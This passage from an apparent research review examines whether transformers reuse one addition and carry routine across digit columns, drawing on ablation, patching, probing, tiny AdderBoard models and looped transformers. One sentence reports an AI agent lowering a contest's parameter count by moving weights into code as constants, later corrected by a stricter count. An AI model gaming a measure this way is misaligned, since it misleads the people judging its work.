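None of the experiments described here withholds part of the column rule from a block of coupled or Abacus IDs, or swaps activations between columns. The closest is a test in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027), which checks whether a model's answers depend on position. It shifts every position reading by the same amount, using inputs no longer than those in training, and counts how many answers change. He and Wu also prove that if a learner uses a quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs get longer, another learner can match it on all the training data and still give different answers on longer inputs.

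He and Wu applied this test to a recurrent network whose memory is addressed by cyclic counters. They gave the network the current step number as an input, then shifted that number. On a modular arithmetic task, the shift changed 33% to 55% of the answers, and the same models were only 29% to 67% accurate at length 500. On three other tasks, including string reversal, the shift changed at most 0.05% of the answers, and the models made no errors at length 500.

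This test would reveal little about whether a coupled transformer has separate copies of the addition circuit. The random offset already trains the model to give the same answer wherever the IDs start, so Model B would pass. A useful test has to be one where a shared circuit and separate copies would give different results.

One way to test for sharing is to withhold part of the column rule at certain position IDs. For example, columns 40 to 49 could contain only the digits 0 to 4 during training, so they would never produce a carry. The test would be to add 7 and 8 there. The IDs still need to appear in training, because otherwise their position vectors would be untrained and even a shared routine might fail. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test by removing the digit 5 from one column, with mixed results, but their model didn't have coupled IDs.

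Two further tests would intervene on the neurons:

| Test | Result with a shared routine | Result with separate copies |
|---|---|---|
| Add 7 and 8 at an ID that had only small digits in training | Correct digit and carry | Errors at the restricted IDs |
| Switch off the neurons that matter most at ID 40 | Errors in every column | Errors only at ID 40 |
| Take the neurons that ID 80 uses and give them the values they had at ID 12 | ID 80 produces the digit from ID 12 | ID 80 loses its digit, because its neurons were inactive at ID 12 |

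The last test should replace only the neurons that ID 80 normally uses. If the researchers copied the whole MLP's activity, the group for ID 12 would produce its digit in the new place too, and Model B would appear to have a shared routine. In the first test, they would also need to check that the heads had fetched the 7 and the 8, since an error could come from the addressing.

The results might also fall between the two extremes. If switching off the neurons for ID 40 caused errors only from about ID 30 to ID 50, the model would probably have several copies of the routine, each shared by a stretch of neighbouring columns.

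## What small adding models show when taken apart

Researchers have studied what each head and layer does in several small adding models. In these models the same few attention heads work in many columns, which rules out a complete separate copy of the routine for each column. It is harder to tell whether the columns also share MLP neurons, except in models too small to hold separate copies. The models add almost perfectly at their training lengths, but the few results on longer numbers are poor.

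### The sub-tasks in each column

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 small models, of which 16 add, 7 subtract and 23 do both. Nearly all have two or three layers with three or four heads each. Each model handles numbers of one length, between 5 and 15 digits, and writes the sign of its answer first, then the digits from left to right.

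A model that writes in this order must work out every carry in advance. The one-layer model that Quirke and Barez studied earlier couldn't do this for long carry chains, so Quirke and colleagues used more layers and made long chains common in the training data. Of the 46 models, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million test questions.

By examining the accurate models, the researchers derived a procedure for addition that consists of these sub-tasks:

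- The digit sum is the last digit of the sum of a column's two digits.
- The carry status is "yes" or "no" if the two digits settle by themselves whether the column produces a carry, and "uncertain" if they add up to 9. In the units column, 9 counts as "no".
- The resolved carry replaces "uncertain" with the answer from further right, so that every column ends up with a definite yes or no.

Each answer digit is the column's digit sum plus the resolved carry from the column to its right, modulo 10. For 653 + 049, the procedure gives:

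| Column | Digits | Digit sum | Carry status | Resolved carry | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3 and 9 | 2 | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Tens | 5 and 4 | 9 | Uncertain | 1 | 9 + 1 = 10, so 0 |
| Hundreds | 6 and 0 | 6 | No | 0 | 6 + 1 = 7 |

A program then searched each model for the places that carry out these sub-tasks. A place qualified if it attended to the right digits, came late enough in the text to have the information it needed, and caused the predicted errors when switched off. In all 27 accurate models that can add, the search found every required sub-task, in an order that works. The head that did each sub-task varied from model to model.

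Agreement between the 27 models is not evidence that any of them reuses the same routine across columns. The search could find the same sub-tasks in the same order in all 27 even if each model had a separate copy of the routine for each column.

### What counts as a node

Quirke and colleagues call each of these places a node. A node is usually one attention head or one MLP at one token, so a head that does the same job at six tokens counts as six nodes.

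To test whether their search had found enough of the circuit, the researchers kept 48 of the 152 nodes in a five-digit model and replaced the output of all the others with an average. The model kept 94% of its original accuracy. When they kept 48 random nodes instead, it got nothing right. In a harsher version of the test, they kept the original 48 nodes but replaced the outputs of the others with values from other sums, and the model kept 62% of its accuracy.

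The 48 nodes in this circuit are uses of at most eight components at different tokens. The model has two layers, each with three heads and an MLP, and a five-digit sum takes up 19 tokens, including the signs and the answer, so there are 8 × 19 = 152 possible nodes. The test is good evidence that the search located most of the parts that do the adding, but whether the columns share those parts depends on which head does what at each token.

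### The same heads in every column

For one six-digit model, Quirke and colleagues published a map that lists the sub-task of each first-layer head at each token. Rearranged by head, it shows a good deal of reuse:

| Sub-task | Heads | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Digit sum | Second and third head together | All six |
| Simple carry (do the two digits reach 10?) | First head | All except the highest |
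| Carry status | First head | Tens to ten-thousands |
| Carry status | Second head | Units and tens |
| Carry status | Third head | Hundred-thousands |

The digit sum is the clearest case of reuse, since the same two heads produce it in every column. The simple carry is nearly as uniform. The carry status is less so. Three heads split the columns among them, out of order, and two of them cover the tens, although the model needs only one. A five-digit model that the researchers studied in detail was similar. One pair of heads produced the digit sum in all five columns, and the remaining head supplied the carry in the four columns that can receive one.

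The 15-digit model has six heads, the same number as the five-digit models, so it has to share some heads between columns. Models for longer numbers also use their heads at more tokens. The two-layer five-digit models used heads at 22 to 30 places, and the 15-digit model used them at 93.

The maps show much less about the MLPs, because they treat each MLP as a single unit, and in any transformer the MLPs run in every column. These models have about ten million parameters (the numbers set by training), which is plenty for an MLP to have separate groups of neurons for different columns, as in the imagined Model B.

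The researchers also patched activations in four of the models. Changing only the carry that decided an answer digit changed that digit and no others, which supports their account of what the nodes compute. However, they swapped activations between different sums, and testing whether columns share a circuit would require swapping them between different columns.

A head may also work in more columns than single ablations show, because other heads may do the same job and compensate when it is removed. When Quirke and colleagues kept only the mapped nodes in a six-digit model that adds and subtracts, it retained 89% of its accuracy on addition but only about half on subtractions with a positive answer. Restoring about ten nodes that the search had missed brought subtraction back to at least 94%. These nodes were heads that the map already listed for other jobs.

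Models that learned both addition and subtraction show a related kind of reuse. In that six-digit model, the heads that produce the digit sum also produce the digit differences for subtraction. The researchers found the same overlap in models trained on both operations from the start and in models into which they had first copied a trained adder. In one of the latter, 40 of the 48 copied nodes were useful for subtractions with positive answers. One head can evidently learn several similar computations, which makes reuse across columns more plausible, since the computation is the same in each column.

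### Adding in one layer and carrying in the next

Better evidence about MLPs comes from Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, who trained two-layer encoders on three-digit numbers with sums below 1,000. The encoders output all three answer digits at once, and all six training runs reached perfect accuracy. The two layers divide the work as follows:

1. Attention in the first layer brings together the two digits of every column at the same time.
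2. The first MLP separates columns whose digits reach 10 from those whose digits don't, and treats a total of 9 as a special case.
3. In the second layer, attention brings in information from the column to the right, so that the model can decide whether a carry arrives.
4. The second MLP adds the carried 1.

Kruthoff tested the last two steps with ablations. With the more important head in the second layer switched off, the model still added a 1 wherever a carry was due, but it also added many 1s where none was due. In sums without any carries, 48% of the hundreds digits and 69% of the tens digits came out 1 too high. The model therefore uses the same head for both columns that can receive a carry.

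Switching off the second MLP had the opposite effect. The table shows the share of digits that were still correct, averaged over the six runs.

| Type of sum | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carries | 90% | 95% | 96% |
| Carry into the hundreds only | 14% | 99% | 96% |
| Carry into the tens only | 89% | 10% | 99% |
| Separate carries into both | 14% | 1% | 99% |

Almost every wrong digit in a column that should have received a carry was exactly 1 too low. The model had added the two digits correctly but left out the carry. Removing one MLP impaired this step in both the tens and hundreds columns, as we would expect if they shared a routine. But a whole MLP could contain separate neurons for adding the carry in each column.

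Kruthoff selected the neurons that were more active in at least one type of carrying sum than in sums without carries, about 86 of the 128. Without them, the model failed on every digit that needed a carry and got all the others right. This still doesn't show whether the tens and the hundreds share carry neurons, because the selection pooled the neurons for all types of carrying sum. If the two positions had separate carry neurons, both groups would have been in the set.

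Two other observations make it more likely that columns share neurons. Kruthoff ordered the neurons along the main direction in which their input weights varied, and those towards one end were mostly active wherever a carry had to be added. The number of carry neurons also grew little with the number of columns. It was about 94 in a four-digit model of the same width, where three columns can receive a carry instead of two. Separate neurons for each column would suggest an increase of about half. The comparison is rough because the counts come from single runs and varied with the training settings.

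### Losing the untrained columns

To test longer numbers, Kruthoff trained new models on three-digit sums padded with leading zeros to six digits. These models got only 10% to 15% of six-digit sums right. One that Kruthoff examined more closely reached about 20% halfway through training but fell to 2% by the end.

Even 20% is far above chance, because a model that wrote random digits in the three untrained columns would get them all right only once in a thousand tries. At that stage the model had learned something that worked in columns where it had never seen a digit other than zero.

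The attention patterns help explain both the partial success and the decline. Kruthoff's models use rotary encoding, and each answer digit is at the same distances from its two operand digits in every column, so a single rule for where to attend works in all of them. Halfway through training, the heads attended to matching digits in all six columns. The pattern then deteriorated in the three untrained columns, while the model kept improving at three-digit sums.

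A likely reason is that the correct answer in the highest columns was always 0 during training, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments, so nothing in the training data helped preserve the longer attention pattern. Even at the halfway point, the first layer also separated large digit sums from small ones less clearly in the untrained columns, which Kruthoff suspects contributed to the errors.

This model comes close to the imagined Model A, which adds correctly but fetches the wrong digits in new columns. It also shows that column transfer can appear during training and then disappear, so a test for it may give different results depending on when training stops. The models handled six-digit sums well only after Kruthoff added a few of them to the training data.

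### Models too small for ten copies

Another way to rule out separate copies of the addition circuit for each digit position is to make the model too small to hold them. Entrants in AdderBoard, a contest run by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, do this incidentally as they try to build the smallest transformer that adds two numbers of up to ten digits. A model qualifies if it gets at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. Entrants can train the weights with a general method or set them directly.

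The contest grew out of an experiment in which Papailiopoulos gave two AI coding agents the same task. One trained a model with 6,080 parameters and the other trained one with 1,644. Smaller models soon set new records, some of which the table shows. Its February figures come from comments in *Smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers* (2026), a Hacker News thread started by the user ks2048.

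| Date | Smallest trained model | Smallest model with weights set directly |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2026 | 311 parameters | 36 parameters |
| March 2026 | 57 parameters | |
| October 2026 | | 5 parameters |

Zarechnev (2026) built the 57-parameter model described in *MicroAdder*. It has one layer, one attention head and an MLP with two neurons, and it writes the answer in reverse. It got all 10,000 random sums right, as well as ten hard cases that include the longest carry chains. The head finds digits by their position codes alone, and the two neurons detect carries.

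With one neuron instead of those two, the model got only about 60% of digits right. Each neuron has five input weights, so ten separate pairs, one for each column, would need 100, which is more than the whole model has. The neurons receive some position information, so their behaviour could shift a little from column to column, but the model has too few weights for ten independently learned routines.

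Zarechnev's result shows that training can find a shared routine when the model's design leaves no alternative, so it is weaker evidence about what larger models do. The routine was also hard to find. With an earlier training method, only about one run in ten succeeded at 75 parameters. At 74 parameters, all three runs succeeded with a later method that began with short numbers and moved on to longer ones. In that method, 80% of the early training sums had many carries, and that share then fell steadily to zero.

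An AI research system described in *Infinity Machine* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) produced the five-parameter model. One of the system's agents designed it from the contest rules in eight minutes. The model has one attention layer with two heads, and it passes carries only through the digits it has already written. It answered all 10,010 test sums correctly. The previous strict record was ten parameters, and a claim of six was in dispute.

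These small counts depend on the counting rules. Papailiopoulos counts a weight once even if the model uses it in several places, and doesn't count fixed position codes. When Santhanalakshmi Ganesan ran the system again, an agent reduced the count to one by moving four weights into the program code as constants. A stricter count put it back at five. The code for *TinyAdder*, a nine-parameter design, includes a comment that the design pushes the limits of the rules. Still, a few hidden constants couldn't hold ten copies of a digit-addition circuit.

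Liu (2026), in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, calculates that a model that looks at only three neighbouring columns would get 99.5% of random sums right, because long carry chains are rare. A model that passes with a score of just over 99% therefore hasn't necessarily learned the full column rule. A perfect score on a test that includes the longest carry chains is much harder to get without that rule. Liu's own model shares weights between columns by design, because it slides one small set of them along the number.

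### A tiny adder without a column routine

A model with no room for separate copies doesn't necessarily have one shared digit routine, because it may not add column by column at all. Alex Litzenberger's 36-parameter model, described in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* (2026), treats the operands as whole quantities. On 653 + 049, the method works like this:

1. Attention multiplies each digit by its power of ten and adds everything up, which gives 702 as a single number inside the model.
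2. The model writes the largest digit that fits in the leading place. No thousands fit into 702, so it writes 0.
3. It subtracts what it has written and moves one place to the right. Seven hundreds fit into 702, which leaves 2.
4. No tens fit into 2, so it writes 0, and then it writes the remaining 2.

The model chooses the digit in the same way at every place, so it does reuse a routine for writing out a number. But it never computes a carry, and it has no step that takes two digits and an incoming carry as input.

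This method has its own length limit, because an 11-digit answer needs 11 digits of precision in one internal number. The usual 32-bit format holds only about seven, so Litzenberger used 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16. Sums longer than that would lose their last digits even if the model found every operand digit correctly. Litzenberger doubts that a transformer could learn this method from examples, partly because its very large internal values would probably make training unstable. The method is therefore a poor guide to what trained models do, but it shows that a model with few parameters doesn't necessarily use a digit routine.

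### Position codes made for ten digits

The smallest AdderBoard models rely on position codes built for ten-digit numbers. The five-parameter design uses a code that repeats every 11 tokens, the length of ten digits and a plus sign. In a padded sum, the matching digits of the two operands therefore have the same code, much as they would with position coupling.

With 11-digit operands, matching digits would be 12 tokens apart. A code that repeats every 11 tokens would pair each digit of the first number with the neighbour of its match. The part of the model that adds two digits and a carry could still work perfectly, but it would receive the wrong digits. Changing the period to 12 might be enough to repair the pairing, since the column rule doesn't depend on the number of columns.

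Zarechnev's model has a similar limit. Its ten position codes are evenly spaced around a circle and rise slightly from one column to the next. Digits in the same column share a code, whether they belong to the operands or the answer. If the pattern continued, the code for an eleventh column would be at the same point on the circle as the code for the units column and differ only in height. The heads might then confuse the two columns, since the model was never trained to tell them apart.

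The contest's test stops at ten digits, and neither Zarechnev nor Santhanalakshmi Ganesan reports results on longer numbers. One user in the Hacker News thread tried a longer sum, 12345678900 + 1, on the 311-parameter trained model, which output 96913456789.

The last seven digits of the wrong answer, 3456789, also occur in the first operand, two columns further to the left. We would expect this error from a model that writes the units first and looks for digits at fixed places in the text. With one more digit in each operand, the answer begins two tokens late, where the model had learned to write the hundreds. We can't establish from a single sum that this is what happened, but a working digit routine would produce those seven digits if its heads had started two columns too far along.

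## Whether one carry step is repeated along a carry chain

A model can use the same heads to add the digits in every column without having a carry step it can repeat. A column's digit sum depends only on that column, but a carry into it can start any number of columns away. Long carry chains are therefore a harder test of reuse than ordinary sums. Jelassi and colleagues' encoders with relative positions added fairly long numbers, but most of their errors were on sums with consecutive carries.

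### Carrying through 99999 + 1

In reversed format, the answer to 99999 + 1 is 000001. The model can work out each incoming carry from the column it has just finished, so repeating one local step in each column handles the whole chain. The model runs all its layers again for each digit, so generating the answer acts as a loop. This is why the single-layer adder that Cho and colleagues built by hand can pass a carry through a thousand columns.

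A model that writes the leading digit first has to resolve the whole chain before it can write the 1 of 100000, and it has a fixed number of layers in which to do so. It could produce what Quirke and colleagues call the resolved carry in several ways, which fail differently on long chains:

- It could move the carry one column per layer. An ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer, so it would have to learn the carry step again in every one, and it would fail on chains with more columns than it has layers for carrying.
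- It could merge neighbouring columns into blocks of two, then four, then eight. Three layers would cover eight columns.
- It could skip the chain. The carry into a column depends only on the nearest column to the right whose digits don't add up to 9, so a head that found that column could settle the carry at once, over any distance.
- It could have a separate detector for each length of chain, and fail on any length without one.

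Only the first of these repeats a carry step column by column, so a model may get long chains right without repeating one. The two-layer encoders that Kruthoff studied couldn't have repeated a carry step along long chains, because they add digits mostly in the first layer, which leaves only the second for carrying.

### One column of lookahead in language models

Pretrained language models normally write the leading digit first. Baeumel, Van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that such models look only one column ahead for a carry. Their proposed rule works like this for the hundreds digit of a sum of two three-digit numbers:

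1. If the tens digits add up to 10 or more, add a carry.
2. If they add up to 8 or less, don't.
3. If they add up to exactly 9, choose at random.

In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so the rule gives the correct first digit, 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, and the rule has a 50% chance of giving 3 instead of the correct 4.

The idea came from an experiment with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal vectors. Baeumel and colleagues took the vectors from just before the model wrote the hundreds digit and tried to read all three digits of the answer from them. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2, which write one digit per token, the probes identified the units digit less than 24% of the time at every layer and did notably better on the tens digit. However, to carry correctly, a model needs to know only whether the units produce a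 carry, not the units digit of the answer. The probes did not test for this carry.

Baeumel and colleagues then wrote five sets of 100 sums, each with a different pattern of carries. The table shows how often three models got the hundreds digit right.

| Pattern | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% | 96% |
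| Carry starts in the tens | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the units passes through the tens | 246 + 155 | 77% | 94% | 68% |
| Tens total 9, but no carry arrives | 256 + 142 | 71% | 80% | 75% |

The errors are concentrated in the two sets whose tens digits total 9, as the rule predicts, but the models did better on these sets than they would by following the rule alone. A model with no information about the units couldn't tell the two sets apart. If it added a carry in 70% of such sums, it would get about 70% of one set right and 30% of the other. The two scores would add up to about 100% whatever percentage of sums it added a carry to. For the three models they add up to 148%, 174% and 143%. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-9B tends to add a carry when unsure, but it would then have got most of the sums in the last row wrong, and it scored 80% on them. The models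 evidently use some information from two columns away, though not reliably.

The overall scores support the same conclusion. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get 97.4% of first digits right, but they assume that all 19 possible totals of two digits are equally likely. With random digits, a total of 9 comes up one time in ten, so the figure should be about 95%. Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8%, above both estimates, while Mistral-7B scored 94% and Gemma-2-2B scored 92.2%.

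With more operands, carries can be larger than 1, and the next column alone determines them less often. The rule's predicted accuracy falls to 87.8% for four numbers and 55.5% for ten. Baeumel and colleagues tested sums of two to 11 three-digit numbers, with 5,000 sums for each count. The models' accuracy on the first digit followed the predicted curve closely but fell below it when there were many operands. Baeumel and colleagues treat the curve as an upper bound for a model that looks one column ahead, but such a model could exceed it by guessing the more likely carry. If the tens digits of four numbers total 19, any carry from the units raises the total to 20 or more, and four random units digits produce a carry 93% of the time. Accuracy close to the curve is therefore consistent with the rule but doesn't show that the models use it.

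Llama-3 writes up to three digits as one token. The 8-billion-parameter version got every answer right in the two three-digit sets that the other models did poorly on, so it can resolve a short carry chain when the whole answer fits into one token. Baeumel and colleagues then used six-digit numbers to make a carry cross from one token to another. Llama-3-70B got the thousands digit right in 79% of sums without carries, 67% of sums with a carry that started in the hundreds, and 48% of sums with a carry that started in the tens and passed through the hundreds. The smaller version showed the same drop. Llama-3-70B also made many errors on other digits, so carry chains explain only part of its errors.

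### An intervention on the carry

To find where the carry signal travels, Baeumel and colleagues patched neurons in Gemma-2-9B that earlier work had linked to the tens digit. In one of their 200 cases, the model received 347 + 231, where the tens produce no carry and the answer starts with 5. They replaced the values of the tens neurons in layers 28 to 31 with those from 347 + 482, where the tens do produce a carry. If those neurons signal a carry to the hundreds, the first digit should change from 5 to 6. On average, the probability of the original digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the next higher digit rose by 48.8 points.

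This is good evidence that the tens neurons influence the hundreds digit through the carry. It doesn't show that the signal can continue along a chain, because the carry in the patched sum started in the tens. A sum such as 347 + 253 would test that, since its tens digits total 9 and produce a carry only because the units do. If patching in the tens neurons' activations from that sum also raised the hundreds digit, those activations would have to include the effect of the carry from the units. Repeating the intervention in other columns would then show whether every column uses the same neurons.

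### Carries of different lengths

Separate detectors for chains of different lengths could explain why the models in Baeumel and colleagues' experiment have some information about the units. A model might have a reliable detector for carries that start in the next column and a weaker one for carries that start two columns away. But a single carry step that works less well when repeated could produce similar scores, so the experiment doesn't show which the models have.

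The pattern of errors within one sum is another clue to whether a model repeats the same carry step. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) took sums with exactly 15 carries of a type it calls "close" and counted how many of them a language model got right before its first mistake. For some models, the counts matched what would be expected if every close carry had the same, independent chance of going wrong. With a 5% chance of error at each carry, such a model would get all 15 right 46% of the time.

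A single carry step used at every position would produce errors that were independent and equally likely at each position, but separate copies that happened to be equally reliable would produce the same pattern. The result is harder to reconcile with a model that works perfectly up to some column and fails beyond it.

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* examines how carries move between columns in a multiplication model. The researchers replaced the vector at the separator token before a column's digit with one from an example with a different carry, then checked whether the output digit shifted by exactly the difference between the two carries. They repeated this for several columns and describe the carry as relayed through the neighbouring column's position in the text. The vectors formed a ring in columns where the incoming carry takes many values, but only arcs in the lowest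 columns. Similar shapes in several columns suggest a common way of representing the carry, but the replacement vectors came from other examples, not other columns, so the tests don't establish that one column's carry would work in another.

### A carry that moves one column per pass

A looped transformer applies the same layer or block of layers several times, so a step it learns for one pass is available in all the others. One way to add with such a loop is to handle one column per pass, as a program in *ALTA* (2024) does. ALTA is a system that compiles hand-written programs into transformer weights without any training. On each pass, the program adds the current digits, writes the result, updates the carry and moves to the next column. It needs six attention heads and an MLP with at least 884 neurons.

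Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, instead describe a program for binary addition that works on all columns at once. In each pass, it adds the two numbers while ignoring carries, then moves the carries one column to the left to form a second number. The next pass adds these two. For 111 + 001, which is 7 + 1 in binary, it goes as follows:

| Pass | Sum without carries | Carries, moved one column left |
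|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0110 | 0010 |
| 2 | 0100 | 0100 |
| 3 | 0000 | 1000 |
| 4 | 1000 | 0000 |

The carry moves one column per pass, and n-digit numbers need at most n + 1 passes. Fan and colleagues wrote the program to show that a repeated step could solve the task. They then trained looped transformers on addition problems and their answers, without intermediate results.

The addition model repeated a three-layer block, had no position encoding, and produced all the digits of the answer at once, in ordinary order. It trained on numbers of up to 19 binary digits and ran the block once per digit, so a 12-digit sum had to be right after 12 passes. Training the same block to finish after many different numbers of passes should encourage it to learn a step that still works when repeated more times.

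With extra passes for longer numbers, the model was still almost perfect on numbers ten digits longer than those it was trained on. An ordinary transformer that wrote one token at a time failed at that length, although it had as many layers as the looped model used in 20 passes. A model that applied its block exactly 20 times for every token did better than the ordinary transformer but worse than the one that matched the number of passes to the length. Putting the original input back in before each pass also improved performance on addition.

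The model needs a rule for when to stop. In the main experiments, Fan and colleagues supplied the correct number of passes. For addition, choosing the pass at which the model was most confident worked almost as well, because the answer stayed the same after the model reached it. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* uses the same task and range of training lengths for models that learn when to stop, and tests them on 20 to 60 digits.

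Fan and colleagues tested random sums, which rarely contain long carry chains. In binary, a column passes on a carry if its digits are 0 and 1, which happens half the time. Fewer than one in 100 random 30-digit sums contain a carry that passes through ten further columns. The hand-written program would therefore finish most of the test sums after a few passes, and a model could score well without repeating a carry step 30 times. Sums like 11111 + 1 would be a better test. If the trained model works like the program, each extra column in the chain should delay the correct answer by one pass.

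### Loops in the Abacus models

In McLeish and colleagues' 16-layer Abacus models, adding loops and repeated input raised accuracy from 92.9% to 99.1% on sums longer than any in training. The design makes it unlikely that this gain came from repeating the carry step.

The best model of that depth applied a block of eight layers twice, whether the numbers had 20 digits or 100. Two passes are too few to move a carry through 100 columns one at a time, but that isn't necessary when the units digit comes first. Re-supplying the input at every layer could halve the errors even without loops. Replacing one pass through 16 different layers with two passes through eight halved the errors again and reduced the number of parameters from 122 million to 64 million.

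Loops also helped on McLeish and colleagues' alignment task, which has no carries. With FIRE or no position encoding, looped models copied a single 1 to its correct place in longer strings more accurately than ordinary models did. The advantage of looping may therefore come partly from finding the right positions more reliably, or from having fewer weights available to fit patterns specific to short sums.

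McLeish and colleagues also took a model that applies one layer 16 times and recorded what it would have output after each pass on a 100-digit sum. The predictions improved over the passes and then stayed fixed, even when the loop continued past 16 passes. The model thus refines each output digit over several passes, which is a different kind of repetition from moving a carry through the columns.

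*What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) proposes that looping helps training by changing the loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of the model's weights. In this theory, the change lets the model move further along a flat valley towards solutions that generalize. If so, a looped model might do better on long inputs even if it had not learned the step its designers intended.

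### Repeated steps in tasks other than addition

The clearest evidence that a looped transformer can learn a step and reuse it beyond its training length comes from tasks other than addition. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) examined the design used by Fan and colleagues and a second design whose number of passes doesn't depend on input length. Their tasks were repeated polynomial calculations, chains of functions on a small set of states, and following a list of relations through a knowledge graph.

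Carrying has the same form as the second task, since each column applies one of three functions to the incoming carry: set it to 0, set it to 1 or leave it unchanged. But Liang and colleagues did not test addition and did most of their analysis on the knowledge graph.

There, the model based on Fan and colleagues' design kept the current entity at the answer position and selected the next relation in each pass. When the researchers replaced the vector at that position with one from another example, the model applied the original example's next relation to the other example's entity. The replacement had the same effect at steps beyond the longest training input, so the model was reusing the same step there.

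Liang and colleagues also found a signal that marks whether the model has already used a relation. In a model trained on inputs of at most 12 tokens, they replaced a relation's vector at the fourteenth step with the vector it has after use. The model then took the correct step only 9.4% of the time. Adding the "not yet used" signal, measured at earlier steps, restored this to 93.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect.

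The second design passed the current entity along the input from one relation to the next, much as a carry passes through columns. In tests with 14 steps, patching in a different entity at position 5 changed the next entity to match in 90.6% of cases. At position 12, beyond the training depth, it did so in 56.25%. Both designs became unreliable at greater lengths because their internal signals deteriorated and the models seldom corrected their errors. The models also sometimes gave the right final answer without representing every intermediate state.

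Such shortcuts would be easy in random sums, where most columns settle their outgoing carry by themselves.

In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a looped model with only 280 parameters to evaluate logical expressions such as ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)). In each pass, the model replaces each of the most deeply nested parts with its value and leaves the rest unchanged. After training on expressions with one or two levels of nesting, it was correct at any depth. Larger versions of the same design also learned modular arithmetic and operations on nested lists perfectly.

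None of these tasks is column addition. The model's position encoding also finds the innermost expressions by counting brackets, so its designers supplied much of the method for locating inputs, as with position coupling. The result shows that a model can learn an exact local step when it can locate the step's inputs and repeat the step as often as necessary.

### Sharing across columns and sharing across layers

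A looped model uses the same weights in every pass, but it can still treat columns differently. If its vectors contain position information, it could have one group of neurons for the tens and another for the hundreds, and use both groups in every pass. Fan and colleagues made this harder by leaving out position encoding, although a model can still get information about a token's position from the causal mask.

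A transformer can also reuse one digit routine in every column without sharing weights between layers. Cho and colleagues' hand-built adder does this with only one layer. An ordinary transformer that writes the units first can do it with different weights in every layer, applying the same routine once for each digit.

The success of looped transformers is therefore most informative about sums in which the model has to resolve the carries before it writes the answer. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that a fixed number of layers is part of what limits ordinary transformers on these sums, and that a model can learn to use extra passes when trained only on the answers. The results don't show that an ordinary transformer has a carry step it could repeat if it had more layers. The extra layers would have their own weights, and the model would have to learn how to use those layers.

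## What a few long examples or a related task add

Training on a few longer sums is another way to test for a shared routine. If a model has learned a routine from short sums that works in any column, a few long examples might be enough for it to use that routine at every length. If the model has learned a separate copy of the routine for each column, each new column should need about as much data as the old ones did. In experiments, a few long examples help much more than we would expect if the copies were separate, but the benefit often stops at the lengths those examples cover.

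### Fifty long products among five thousand

Jelassi and colleagues tried adding a few long examples for multiplication, where relative positions had not been enough for models to generalize to longer numbers. Their universal transformers learned to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three, but got no products right when the longer number had six digits. The researchers then used 35-digit numbers in 50 of the 5,000 training examples, a method they call priming. With relative positions, the primed model was close to 100% accurate on both five-digit and 35-digit numbers.

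Fifty examples are probably too few to teach 35-digit multiplication without help from the short ones. When the researchers instead trained a model on short products and then fine-tuned it only on 35-digit ones, it needed about 1,000 of them and lost its ability to multiply five-digit numbers. Each digit of the product depends on three neighbouring digits of the long number, which can form 1,000 combinations, and 50 examples contain at most 50 of these in any one column. The primed model therefore probably drew on the short products, on other columns of the long ones, or on both.

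The model needed at least 25 long examples to generalize to 35 digits, but only ten to generalize to six. The number needed grew slowly with the size of the training set, from 30 for a set of 1,000 examples to 100 for a set of 100,000.

Models with absolute positions needed ten times as many long examples, 500 out of 5,000, to reach 95% accuracy on 35-digit numbers. This fits the view that absolute positions make a routine harder to share across digits. But these models also had to learn vectors for the positions that short numbers don't reach, which would take extra data even with a shared routine.

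### Why priming did not spread to other lengths

Priming at one length did not produce a model that worked at every length:

| Long examples in the training set | Longer numbers the model can multiply |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| Fifty with 35 digits | 35 digits only |
| Even lengths only | Even lengths only |
| 500 spread over all lengths from 6 to 35 | All of these lengths, with over 95% accuracy |

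A lack of trained copies can't explain these gaps, because a model trained on 32-digit and 34-digit numbers has already trained on digits in every place of a 33-digit number. The new part is where the number ends. Jelassi and colleagues aligned numbers on the left, so when the priming set had only even lengths, no long number ended at an odd place.

A routine that worked the same way at every digit position should have handled this. The model had evidently learned something tied to the number's length or the position where it ended. We can't tell from exact-match accuracy how much of the computation this affected.

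Two other results suggest that examples of one length do help the model learn other lengths. If the number of examples needed rises linearly from 10 at six digits to 50 at 35 digits, priming all 30 lengths separately would take about 900 examples, but 500 were enough to prime them together. The model also learned 35-digit multiplication faster and more accurately from a mixture of 34-digit and 35-digit examples than from 35-digit examples alone, although most other mixtures failed.

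Multiplication may also be a poor guide to addition. When one factor has three digits, a column can combine three products and a carry of up to 26, while a column in the addition of two numbers has two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. Jelassi and colleagues' models with relative position embeddings extended addition to longer numbers without priming, so whatever tied multiplication to particular lengths was less of an obstacle for addition.

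### The data needed for one length and for many

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, tested whether training data for one list length reduces the amount needed for others. Their models added lists of two to ten numbers modulo 5. For each length, they found the size of the smallest training set that taught a model that length alone. They then divided the sum of these sizes by the size of the smallest set that taught one model all the lengths. A result above 1 means that learning the lengths together takes less data than learning them separately, and a result below 1 means that it takes more.

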